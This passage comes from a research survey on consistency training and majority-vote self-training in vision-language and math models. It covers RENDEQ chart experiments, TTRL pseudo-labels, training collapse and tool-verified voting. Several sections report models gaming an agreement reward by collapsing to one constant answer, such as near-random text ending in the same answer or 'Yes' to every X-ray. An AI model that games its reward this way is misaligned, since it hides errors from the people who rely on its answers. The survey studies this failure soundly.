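Mistakes that models pick up naturally may not respond to consistency training in the same way. The planted sycophancy came from about 20 examples, whereas a common misconception may come from thousands of documents and be tied to much else that the model has learned. Africa and Mani did not reword factual questions and count how many right and wrong answers became stable. They show that some faults became more common after consistency training. The word "entrench" also suggests that the faults became harder to correct, but they did not test this by trying to remove one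 after the training.

They advise correcting coherent faults before consistency training and testing the model again afterward. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to train for consistency much more widely, but they cite the sycophancy result as a counterexample. They recommend combining consistency with an ordinary loss based on known answers or rewards, and they also allow a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. That penalty could prevent collapse, but it would not correct a fault already present in the earlier version.

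## A chart-reading model fine-tuned on its own majority answers

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) studied mistakes that models already make when they read charts, whereas Africa and Mani planted the faults they studied. Khanbayov and Kurban built *RENDEQ*, a collection of artificial charts that shows each dataset in eight styles and includes the exact answer to every question. Three models became more accurate when the researchers took the majority answer across the eight styles. When they fine-tuned one of these models on its majority answers, it gave the same answer across styles more often but became less accurate.

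### One set of data, eight drawings

A reworded question may not mean exactly the same as the original, so a model could answer it differently because the meaning changed. In RENDEQ, a program makes up the numbers, draws the chart and computes the answer from the numbers. One bar chart shows South at 93.8, Site D at 92.8, Q4 at 82.5, Site C at 8.2 and Q3 at 5.3, and the question is "Which category has the highest value?" The answer is South whatever colors, fonts and gridlines the program uses. If a model answers South for one drawing and Site D for another, the difference comes from the model, not from a change in the question.

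The drawings may still differ in how easy they are to read. One style option concerns the labels on the bars. If these labels give the values, the gap between South and Site D is obvious with them and hard to see without them. Disagreement shows that the model's answer depends on the style, but some styles may have given the model less information than others.

The collection has three separately generated sets of 350 questions, each spread evenly over seven kinds of chart. Khanbayov and Kurban tested Qwen2.5-VL at 7 and 3 billion parameters, and InternVL2-8B. They report how many questions fell at each level of agreement and the model's accuracy at that level, which is enough to estimate how many answers were safe across the eight drawings.

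| Model | Right on a single drawing | Same answer in all eight | Right in all eight | Same wrong answer in all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 41.0% | about 37% | about 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1% | 36.3% | about 31% | about 5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3% | 27.0% | about 25% | about 2% |

Between 40 percent and just over half of the right answers were therefore lucky. Some of the disagreement between drawings came from the software that drew the chart. Answers differed in 45.7 percent of pairs drawn by different plotting programs and in 35.5 percent of pairs drawn by the same program. Most other style options, such as the spacing of tick marks, had no clear effect.

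### When agreement guarantees a right answer

Imagine showing a model a chart in every possible style. Let $p$ be the share of drawings to which it gives the right answer, and let $w$ be the largest share that goes to any one wrong answer. Agreement, $A$, is the share of the most common answer, whichever that is:

$$A = \max(p, w).$$

To tell from $A$ whether the most common answer is right, one needs an assumption about how the mistakes are distributed. The wrong answers together have a share of $1-p$. Suppose that no single wrong answer takes more than $1/L$ of that:

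$$w \le \frac{1-p}{L}.$$

With $L = 1$, all the errors could be the same, while $L = 4$ requires at least four different wrong answers. If the most common answer is wrong, then $A$ equals $w$, so

$$A = w \le \frac{1-p}{L} \le \frac{1}{L}.$$

It follows that whenever agreement is above $1/L$, the most common answer is right.

Two hypothetical models each answer South, the correct answer, in 40 percent of drawings. The first spreads its errors evenly, giving each of the other four categories 15 percent. Its largest wrong share is a quarter of the 60 percent it gets wrong, so $L$ is 4 and the threshold is 25 percent. The model's 40 percent agreement is above that threshold, which guarantees that its most common answer is right even though it answers wrongly in 60 percent of drawings.

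The second model answers Site D, whose bar is nearly as tall, in the remaining 60 percent of drawings. Its $L$ is 1 and its threshold is 100 percent, which agreement cannot exceed. Its answers agree with each other more often than the first model's do, but its most common answer is wrong.

Calculating $L$ for these models required knowing that the correct answer was South. Someone who saw only a 60 to 40 split could not tell which answer was right. In practice, one would have to estimate $L$ on questions with known answers and assume that the estimate holds for new ones.

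Khanbayov and Kurban estimated it from questions that had a fixed set of possible answers and that the majority got wrong. The median was 1.33 for both Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL, which correspond to thresholds of 75 and 67 percent. A model that was wrong in all eight draws and gave the same wrong answer in six would have a value of 1.33. The estimate was exactly 1 for 27 to 31 percent of these questions.

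The median can't support a guarantee, because $L$ has to hold for every question. The lowest estimate was 1, which is too low to guarantee anything. Half of the wrong majorities came from errors at least as concentrated as the median, and on some of those questions a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

The limitations section of the same paper still describes $L$ as unmeasured. That section may be out of date, but the estimates are also rough. With only eight drawings, the leading wrong answer tends to take a larger share than it would in the long run, so the estimates of $L$ are probably too low.

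Having few drawings also inflates the measured agreement. Suppose a model never gets a question right and gives each of four wrong answers a quarter of the time. Its true agreement is 25 percent, exactly at the threshold for $L = 4$, so nothing is certified. But in eight independent drawings, some wrong answer will come up at least three times in about 96 percent of cases, which puts the measured agreement above the threshold. The theorem also does not directly cover questions whose answer is a number, which make up most of the collection.

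Agreement is still useful evidence. Given a random pair of questions, one that a model mostly gets right and one that it mostly gets wrong, the chance that agreement is higher on the first is 86 to 91 percent, depending on the model. For two of the three models, agreement distinguished such questions better than the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, and for the third it did about as well. In an earlier version of the experiment, a software error caused one plotting program to draw every chart, and agreement did worse for all three models. So agreement is informative only if the drawings vary in ways that affect the model.

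### Voting without training

Khanbayov and Kurban took the most common of the eight answers for questions with a fixed set of options, and the median for numerical questions. This raised accuracy by 5.5 to 6.1 points over a single answer, to 70.1 percent for the larger Qwen model, 62.6 percent for the smaller one and 62.4 percent for InternVL.

Asking about one drawing eight times, with some randomness in the answers, did almost nothing. Accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. If something about a particular drawing misleads a model, it presumably misleads it in most of the samples, and the vote then confirms the mistake. Redrawing the chart gives the model a chance to avoid it. (Xu and colleagues found something similar with text, where repeated sampling failed to reveal answers that misleading context could overturn.)

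A majority vote can be safer than a single reading. A model that reads a chart correctly in six styles out of eight may still misread any one drawing, but a majority over a fresh set of eight drawings would nearly always be right. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that appear in every style, and it takes eight times as much computation.

### Training on the vote

To avoid that drawback, one could try training the model to give the majority answer from a single drawing. Khanbayov and Kurban did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using LoRA and without giving it the correct answers. They trained it for three passes over 250 questions about bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line and scatter charts, and held out 100 questions about pie charts and charts with a logarithmic axis. Three of the five runs used the same set of charts with different random seeds, and the other two used the remaining sets. The table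 gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Run | Trained charts: single drawing | Trained charts: majority | Held-out charts: single drawing | Held-out charts: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, first seed | −3.8 | −6.4 | −18.8 | −27.2 |
| Set 1, second seed | +0.6 | −4.4 | −10.5 | −18.8 |
| Set 1, third seed | +1.0 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −10.4 |
| Set 2 | −11.4 | −21.2 | −12.8 | −24.0 |
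| Set 3 | −5.1 | −10.4 | −12.1 | −18.5 |

In all five runs, the majority answer on the held-out charts became less accurate, by 10.4 to 27.2 points, while agreement rose. The direction seems reliable, but the size of the fall varied a lot, even between runs on the same charts. All five runs used the same model and training configuration.

Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that training for agreement breaks the connection between agreement and correctness. Their results on the trained charts support this, since agreement became a worse guide to which answers were right in every run. On the held-out charts, agreement became a somewhat better guide in every run, even as accuracy fell. The researchers interpret this as the model growing more confident on charts it now reads less accurately, but their measure captures only how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, not how high agreement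 is.

### Why the majority answer moved

A natural explanation is that the training sharpened the model's answers, making common ones more common and rare ones rarer. One way to write this is to raise each answer's probability $P(x)$ to a power $s$ greater than 1 and rescale:

$$P_s(x) = \frac{P(x)^s}{\sum_y P(y)^s}.$$

With $s = 2$, the model that spread its errors over four categories answers South 64 percent of the time, up from 40 percent. The model that kept answering Site D answers South 31 percent of the time, down from 40 percent. Sharpening therefore helps when the most common answer is right and hurts when it is wrong, but it never changes which answer is most common.

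On this account, the accuracy of the majority answer should not change, and accuracy on a single drawing should move toward it. For this model, the majority answer was about 6 points more accurate than the answer from a single drawing over the whole collection, so accuracy on a single drawing should have improved. Both measures fell on the held-out charts.

Khanbayov and Kurban's explanation is that the training made the model give wrong answers more consistently on charts where its majority answer was already wrong, especially scatter charts. In two of the three sets, accuracy on single scatter charts fell from between 20 and 32 percent to 6 percent or less, as would happen if the model gave its wrong majority answers more often. But a majority answer that was wrong before training and stayed wrong can't have lowered majority accuracy, and scatter charts weren't among the held-out types.

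The model never trained on pie charts or logarithmic axes, so the harm to its answers there must have come from training on other questions. Something similar happened on the charts it did train on, where majority accuracy fell by the equivalent of 9 to 53 questions out of 250. On at least that many charts, the model presumably had the right answer as its training target and still ended up with a wrong majority.

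Such influence between questions is normal, because every question changes the same parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured it in models rewarded for matching their majority answer in mathematics. A problem's own label accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. Randomly reversing 20 percent of the rewards left the overall direction of training intact, but when the reversals followed a rule based on response length, the direction turned by about 73 degrees. Mistakes therefore tend to cancel out unless they have a common source, in which case they add up.

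Chart-reading errors may well have a common source. Of the 215 wrong-majority questions used to estimate $L$ for the smaller Qwen model, 150 involved scatter charts. A single systematic error, such as misjudging trends, could produce many wrong labels that all push the parameters in the same direction. $L$ does not measure this, because it describes how concentrated the errors are within one question. Training three times on the same labels probably made the problem worse. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that when a language model trains on one of its own answers per prompt, the second pass over those answers causes most of the sharpening.

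One of two other possible explanations is that narrow fine-tuning damaged the model for reasons largely unrelated to wrong labels. A model trained only on charts with ordinary axes might start to read logarithmic axes as ordinary ones, even if every label is correct. Khanbayov and Kurban compare the fine-tuned model only with the original. Training a second copy on the correct answers to the same 250 questions would show how much of the fall the wrong labels caused.

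The other explanation concerns numerical questions, where the "majority" answer is a median and sharpening can move it. Suppose the true value is 60 and a model reads 50 in three drawings and 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 in the other five. The median is 60.5, which is nearly right. Sharpening favors the most common reading, 50, so the median can fall to 50 without any influence from other questions. This could explain part of the fall in majority accuracy. It could explain the fall on single drawings only if the most common readings were less accurate than the average reading.

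So errors probably did spread between questions, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Training on majority answers also doesn't always do this kind of harm. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on its own majority solutions to 83 competition math problems. Its accuracy on those problems went from 66.0 to 66.5 percent and changed by less than a percentage point on three other tests.

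### A similar recipe that raised average scores

Khanbayov and Kurban present their result as the opposite of one in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026). Kaya and colleagues worked mainly with SmolVLM2-2.2B, a small model that answers questions about images. They made 16 altered copies of each question, for example by blurring or rotating the picture and adding typing errors to the text. To generate each token of the answer, they averaged the model's next-token probabilities over all the copies and chose the most probable token.

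This is a form of voting and needs no training. In a second method, they fine-tuned the model on the majority answer, repeated the process over three rounds and took the final answer. They tested both methods on 1,000 questions from each of nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original model | Averaging only | Averaging and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 74.2 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| OCRBench | 72.9 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
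| OCRVQA | 0.0 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| GQA | 0.0 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| TextVQA | 73.2 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| AI2D | 68.5 | 69.6 | 67.4 |
| MME-RealWorld | 27.8 | 31.9 | 31.4 |
| AMBER | 68.7 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
| COCO Captions | 9.1 | 16.9 | 35.9 |
| Mean | 43.8 | 48.3 | 50.3 |

The average score rose with training, but the gains were uneven. The trained model scored below the original on three of the nine benchmarks, and more than 90 percent of the total gain came from OCRVQA, GQA and COCO. The original model scored zero on OCRVQA and GQA, which accept only an exact match with the expected text. A model that gets none of 1,000 questions right is probably answering in the wrong form, for instance with a full sentence instead of a word, so some of the improvement may be in format. COCO has no single right answer, and its score measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with captions written by people.

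Compared with averaging alone, training raised four scores and lowered five. COCO accounts for the whole difference between the two methods' mean scores. Among the six benchmarks where the original model scored above 10, training beat averaging only on ChartQA, by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that training can disrupt what a model already does well.

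The two studies therefore conflict less than Khanbayov and Kurban suggest. They mention that the models, the images and the way of combining answers differ, but not that Kaya and colleagues restore the original parameters before every new question, which may be the most important difference. A wrong majority answer can then affect only the question it came from, whereas in the RENDEQ experiment it could affect every later answer.

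Training can still do harm when the parameters are restored. Kaya and colleagues also tried a version of the model with only 256 million parameters. Its score on ChartQA fell from 65.1 to 59.4 with averaging, and to 55.1 with training. Restoring the parameters prevents errors from spreading between questions, so training on a combined answer must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones on the same questions it trained on, perhaps because a few steps of training disturb such a small model. In a version with 500 million parameters, the ChartQA score rose slightly with both methods.

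Accuracy figures don't measure one safety advantage of voting over training on the vote. A split among the eight drawings shows the user that the answer may be right only by luck, so they can check it or leave the question open. Training removes many of those splits. On the charts that Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on, the remaining splits were also a poorer guide to which of its answers were wrong.

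## Rewarding agreement with the majority answer in mathematics

Fine-tuning a chart-reading model on its own majority answers made it less accurate. In mathematics, rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer has produced large gains, but it has also made some models settle on wrong answers.

### From voting to training on the vote

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed the voting method, called self-consistency, in 2022. A model solves a problem several times, with some randomness in how it reasons, and the answer it reaches most often becomes its final answer. The vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt because correct solutions all reach the same number, while mistaken ones can reach many different numbers. In the same year, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on those of its own solutions that had reached the majority answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models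 Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods of this kind typically stopped after one or a few rounds.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, made the process continuous. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions of the test itself, without the answers. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
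2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less so, and the next vote uses the updated model.

The last step subtracts the problem's average reward from each solution's reward. Suppose four of ten solutions reach 12, three reach 15 and three reach other numbers. The average reward is 0.4, so the solutions that reach 12 score +0.6 and all the others score −0.4. If the right answer is 15, training makes the model reach it less often. Once all ten solutions agree, every score is zero and the problem stops affecting the model.

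### What improved

Wilson and colleagues cite figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With training, its accuracy with a 64-sample vote rose from 66.4 to 85.2 percent, and the accuracy of a single solution rose from 46.7 to 83.4 percent, higher than the original vote. Before training, the vote was about 20 points more accurate than a single solution, so the model often got the same problem right in some samples and wrong in others. Afterward the gap was less than 2 points, and right answers were both more common and far more stable across samples.

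Some of this gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9 percent of the easiest problems but 36.3 percent of those at the middle level. Its solutions to the easiest problems were also the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. It presumably did worse and wrote more on easy problems because it had trouble finishing, or putting its answer where the program checks for it. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2 percent of them, using 624 tokens on average.

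The method improves accuracy less when the model already answers properly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to the instruction-tuned version of the same small model. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.2 to 77.9 percent, whereas Zuo and colleagues had raised the untuned version's accuracy from 32.7 to 73.0 percent. Wilson and colleagues also cite, as a limitation of their own work, evidence that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

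### Wrong majorities and sampling noise

The method seems to work even where the majority answer is usually wrong. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right only 37 percent of the time at the start of training, yet Zuo and colleagues calculate that 92 percent of the rewards were correct. They attribute this to what they call a "Lucky Hit", in which a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of zero because it differs from the pseudo-label, even though the pseudo-label is also wrong. Lucky hits were frequent because the untrained model's answers were scattered, with the most common one making up just 16.6 percent of them.

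The 92 percent accuracy of the rewards is only about five points better than giving every solution a zero. Before training, the model solved 12.9 percent of these problems on a single try, so zeros would have been correct about 87 percent of the time, but they would have taught the model nothing. Whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons a pseudo-label can be wrong. The model may favor a wrong answer, so that even unlimited samples would produce a wrong majority, which they call population-majority bias. Or the model may favor the right answer, but a small set of samples happens to produce a different majority. This sampling noise can also let a right answer win a vote that it would lose with enough samples.

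Their analysis assumes that each problem has just two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one solution is right and $m$ the number of solutions in the vote. The chance that the vote differs from the long-run majority is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2},$$

which shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. What this does for accuracy depends on which side of one half $\rho$ lies. If a model solves a problem 60 percent of the time, a single sample gives the right pseudo-label 60 percent of the time, a vote of 31 samples about 87 percent and a vote of 101 about 98 percent. If it solves the problem 40 percent of the time, the same three figures are 40, 13 and 2 percent. Taking more samples then removes the luck that sometimes let the right answer win.

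Now let $\alpha$ be the share of problems on which the long-run majority is wrong, and suppose that $\rho$ is at least $\gamma$ away from one half on every problem. The share of wrong pseudo-labels then differs from $\alpha$ by at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, that is 0.28 for 64 samples and 0.006 for 256. Wang and colleagues use this to limit the trained model's expected error against the true answers, $R$:

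$$R \le \tilde{R} + \alpha + e^{-2m\gamma^2} + G_N.$$

Here $\tilde{R}$ is the model's error measured against its pseudo-labels, and $G_N$ is a term that shrinks as the number of training examples $N$ grows. More samples and more data reduce the last two terms but do not change $\alpha$.

This is an upper limit, so a model trained on bad labels could turn out badly but won't necessarily. Assuming only two possible answers also makes the situation look worse than it often is in mathematics. When wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with much less than half of the votes, as the agreement threshold for charts showed.

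Other papers reach a similar conclusion for single problems. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a period in training, the "extinction window", when the correct answer loses its majority and the reward stops being reliable.

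When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, almost all of the majority answers used as labels were wrong. As training went on, the share of solutions that agreed with the majority approached 100 percent, and accuracy fell from 0.8 percent to zero. The rise in agreement matters more than the small drop in accuracy, because a model whose wrong answers had varied now gave the same wrong answer to a problem nearly every time. All four training methods they compared collapsed on this model and test, including their own, which makes smaller updates when the vote is split. That adjustment can soften the effect of sampling noise, but they argue that nobody can generally tell a decisive wrong majority from a decisive right one without outside information.

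### Gains followed by collapse

Collapse can also follow a long period of real improvement. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same reward on large training sets and tested it on other problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the true answers. With the third, DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 mostly competition problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while training on the true answers kept producing small gains.

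The reward jumped suddenly when accuracy fell. When the researchers read the model's output, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. A constant answer earns the highest possible reward for agreement, which is also why MedGemma answered "Yes" about every X-ray.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the same kind of training did not reduce accuracy. The model came to give the same answer every time on nearly every problem, after which the reward had nothing left to change. Shafayat and colleagues think that a large training set is riskier because new problems keep pushing the model to agree with itself, which it can easily do by giving one answer to everything. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, likewise report that small datasets prevent collapse, even when all of the model's initial preferences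 are wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the AIME 2025 run, unless "collapse" means only damage to a model's general ability. On larger datasets, every method they tried that relied on the model's own signals first helped and then hurt. The timing depended on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, not on engineering choices.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, equal to 1 percent of DAPO. Another was to train only on the third of the problems where the original model's answers agreed most often. The third was to take all pseudo-labels from the original model and never update them, which made training more stable with about the same accuracy.

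Rewording the problems may help too. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that also takes votes on rephrased versions of each problem. In tests on three Qwen models, ordinary majority votes became much less accurate during training, while votes under this method stayed accurate on both the original and the rephrased problems. A mistake that depends on one phrasing is less likely to win both votes, but the method doesn't filter out mistakes that most of the model's answers share under both phrasings. It was also among the four methods that collapsed on AIME 2025.

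### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that because training on any problem changes the same parameters, a wrong label does lasting harm only if it pushes those parameters in the same direction as other wrong labels.

One can picture each problem's push as an arrow. If $n$ arrows have a typical length $s$, the length $L$ of their sum satisfies

$$L^2 = n s^2\,\big(1 + (n-1)\,c\big),$$

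where $c$ measures how far the arrows point the same way on average. With no common direction, $c$ is zero, so 100 errors of length 1 add up to a length of only 10. If all of them point the same way, $c$ is 1 and they add up to 100. True answers produce arrows with some common direction, presumably because many problems reward the same good habits. In a large enough batch, their sum outgrows errors that have no common direction, however often the labels are wrong. If the errors do share a direction, they grow as fast as the useful part, and a larger batch doesn't remove them.

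To find out which case applies, the researchers measured these pushes in Qwen3-4B-Base. On problems where the majority was right, $c$ was 0.022 for true answers. For the errors that majority voting introduced, it was below 0.0005, about the same as for random rewards. They estimate that the common direction of the true answers begins to dominate in batches of about 40 to 50 problems, and they trained on batches of 256.

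The two kinds of update could be compared on 76 problems in the first batch that had wrong majority answers. On 82 percent of these, the update from majority voting still raised the model's expected correctness. This is a first-order estimate, calculated from the slope at the model's current parameters without taking the step and testing the model again. The other problems in the batch contributed about ten times as much to the agreement with the true-answer update as each problem's own wrongly labeled solutions did.

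The 82 percent figure leaves out the hardest problems. The comparison requires problems that the model solves in some but not all of its 16 attempts, which excluded 92 of the 256. The model's majority answer was rarely right, so it probably never solved most of these 92. On problems it never solves, majority voting can still reward a wrong answer, while using the true answers would give no reward. When Wilson and colleagues included the 92 problems, the part of the update that pointed away from the true-answer direction grew from 43 to 75 percent of the length of the true-answer update. On average, that part still showed no consistent wrong direction.

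Their results on problems outside the training set are more direct evidence that learning carries over. On 66 of 134 hard problems from MATH-500, the untrained model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as repeating the vote without training would correct. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong. So training on majority answers can correct a model's wrong majority answers, which could not happen if training only made the model give its existing majority answer to each problem more often.

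Rewarding agreement with the true answers still works better. On all of MATH-500, majority rewards raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while true-answer rewards raised it to 84.5 percent. The gains in single-solution accuracy were much closer, at 24 points with majority rewards and 26 with true answers. Majority rewards therefore mainly taught the model to give its existing majority answers more reliably, and did less to improve the accuracy of those answers.

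In the published comparisons that Wilson and colleagues collected, training on majority votes improved scores by 55 to 111 percent as much as training on true answers did. The figures above 100 come from models that had trained on the test questions. The collection does not include a less favorable result from *RESTRAIN*, in which Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of reward on the same 14,000 problems. The model's average score on six tests rose from 38.0 to 42.2 percent with majority voting and to 51.4 percent with true answers, so voting produced less than a third of the gain.

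### Errors with a common source

Wilson and colleagues state that cancellation fails when many problems share an error, and give widely held misconceptions as an example. If a model has absorbed the same false belief from many documents, its wrong majority answers on related questions will push training in the same direction, and a larger batch will only make that push more consistent.

They also warn that reusing the same problems can make errors accumulate. Their own run used new problems at every step, but its errors were still not quite independent. Over nine steps, they added up slightly faster than errors in random directions would have.

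This warning helps to explain the AIME 2025 run. Wang and colleagues used batches of 24 problems, but in every model that Wilson and colleagues measured, the useful direction began to dominate only with more problems than that. Wang and colleagues also went through the same 30 problems up to 240 times, and the model almost never found a right answer, so there was little useful signal to outweigh the errors. The two papers are compatible here because each describes conditions that the other's main experiments did not meet.

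Researchers disagree about whether to take the majority vote once, from the original model, or to keep updating it during training. Wilson and colleagues found that pseudo-labels from the original model were almost as accurate as labels from the current one, but delivered 63 percent of the useful part of the update, compared with 98 percent for the current model's labels. Zuo and colleagues also credit much of their success to updating the labels. But Shafayat and colleagues got similar accuracy from fixed labels, with less risk of collapse. Both findings could be right if fixed labels push the model less strongly in every direction, including toward giving the same answer to every question.

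### Letting a program check the answers

A calculation can sometimes reveal a confident mistake that a model's own votes can't. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to the vote. A second language model turns the reasoning in each solution into a short computer program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes, usually five. The rest of the training stays the same.

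Suppose that six of ten solutions reach a wrong answer and four reach the right one. An ordinary vote rewards the wrong answer. Now suppose that a solution that passes the check counts as five votes and any other solution counts as one. If two of the right solutions pass and none of the wrong ones do, the right answer wins by 12 votes to 6. If one of the wrong solutions also passes by mistake, the right answer still wins by 12 to 10.

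This tolerance matters because the checker is unreliable. With a small coding model, it judged only about 73 percent of solutions correctly, and discarding every solution that failed the check worked less well than giving extra votes to those that passed. Even so, the method beat ordinary majority rewards in all 15 combinations of model and test. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8 percent under ordinary majority rewards. Most of the differences were small, and 5 points on a 30-problem test is only one and a half problems, but 15 wins out of 15 would be surprising if the check had no effect.

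Liao and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from the act of checking rather than from knowledge the second model adds. To test this, they let each model write its own checks. Two of the three models kept nearly all of their gain on AIME 2024, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept only about 1 point of its 5-point gain.

These checks probably catch calculation errors better than misunderstandings. The program follows the solution's reasoning, so if the model has misread the problem, the program may correctly carry out the wrong calculation and confirm the answer. An error shared by many solutions could then pass many times and collect even more votes than before.

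A stricter check had a much larger effect on Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are different", then A must be a knave and B a knight. Liao and colleagues had the checker translate each puzzle into logical constraints for a solver, a program that determines whether they can all hold at once. Training with ordinary majority rewards lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 percent, while training with the solver's checks raised it to 78.5 percent. But a solver that can solve the puzzle comes close to supplying the correct answer, so this result resembles training on known answers more than training for consistency.

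### From mathematics to isolated facts

None of these studies trained models on questions such as when someone was born. The nearest test is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that require both knowledge and reasoning. Wang and colleagues applied test-time reinforcement learning to GPQA and to two sets of mathematics problems, one of them also multiple-choice. The table shows the accuracy of five instruction-tuned models before and after training.

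| Model | MATH-500 (open answers) | MMLU-Pro mathematics (multiple choice) | GPQA (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% → 62.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% | 24.1% → 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 70.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% | 29.6% → 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% → 79.5% | 72.4% → 76.1% | 34.3% → 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2% → 77.9% | 55.2% → 65.9% | 25.8% → 28.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% → 57.4% | 43.5% → collapsed | 26.4% → 27.9% |

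Every model improved on MATH-500, but none gained more than 2.6 points on GPQA, or about five of its 198 questions. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, some models gained slightly more on GPQA, up to 4.9 points, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points despite its large improvement on MATH-500.

The subject can't be the whole explanation, because three of the models also got worse at multiple-choice mathematics. One fell to 10.9 percent, close to what random guessing gives on questions with ten options. Multiple choice may remove two protections that open answers provide. There are fewer possible wrong answers, so wrong answers match a wrong pseudo-label more often. The same few letters are also the answers to every question, so a general push toward one letter can increase agreement on all questions at once, and the updates don't cancel out. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.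 Their own method, which makes smaller updates when votes are split, raised the model that had fallen to 10.9 percent to 45.3 percent, so unstable training must have been part of the problem.

Isolated facts pose a further difficulty, even when the answers are open. Practicing some algebra problems can help a model solve others because they call for the same skills, but learning one person's birth date does not reveal anyone else's. Training Qwen3-8B on known answers to other factual questions raised its average accuracy on PopQA only slightly. In terms of Wilson and colleagues' formula, the useful pushes from unrelated facts probably have little direction in common, so a much larger batch would be needed before they outgrew the errors. Even if the errors canceled completely, the model would only avoid harm and would not learn a date it never knew.

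ChatGPT gave several birth dates for the singer Jon Micah Sumrall, all of them wrong, so training on the majority answer would have made one of the wrong dates stable. Falcon-7B, by contrast, gave wrong birth dates with perfect consistency. If all the samples already agree, rewarding agreement changes nothing and the error stays.

An outside check on a fact also differs from a check on a calculation. A program can recompute a sum from the question alone, but it has to look up a person's birth date. Liao and colleagues suggest retrieval systems as a future source of checks, which could work well if the documents are accurate. The correct answers would then come from the documents, and the model's agreement with itself would add little.

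## What has to be safe: the answer, the trained model or the training run

A model trained on its own answers, with no outside check, still gives many right answers that stay the same however the question is worded. Whether those answers are safe depends on what counts as the way the model produced them. An example with invented numbers shows how much this definition matters.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to 60 percent of the possible rewordings of a question, and one particular wrong answer to the rest. The chance that two independently chosen rewordings get the same answer is

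$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52.$$

A researcher now picks one rewording at random, takes the model's answer to it, and trains the model to give that answer to every rewording. If the training works perfectly and affects no other question, agreement rises from 52 to 100 percent, but the chance that the chosen answer is right is still 60 percent.

Suppose the researcher does this for 100 such questions and tests each in five rewordings. Before training, the model would be right in all five on about 8 questions ($0.6^5$ is 0.078) and wrong in all five on about 1. After training, it would be right in all five on about 60 and wrong in all five on about 40. Anyone who counted an answer as safe when the model was right in every wording would report more than seven times as many safe answers, though average accuracy had not changed.

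A vote does slightly better. If the researcher takes the majority of five sampled answers, the chance that the label is right is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.6^j\,0.4^{5-j} \approx 0.68.$$

For a question that the model gets right in only 40 percent of rewordings, the same vote lowers the chance to 32 percent.

### Three descriptions of one success

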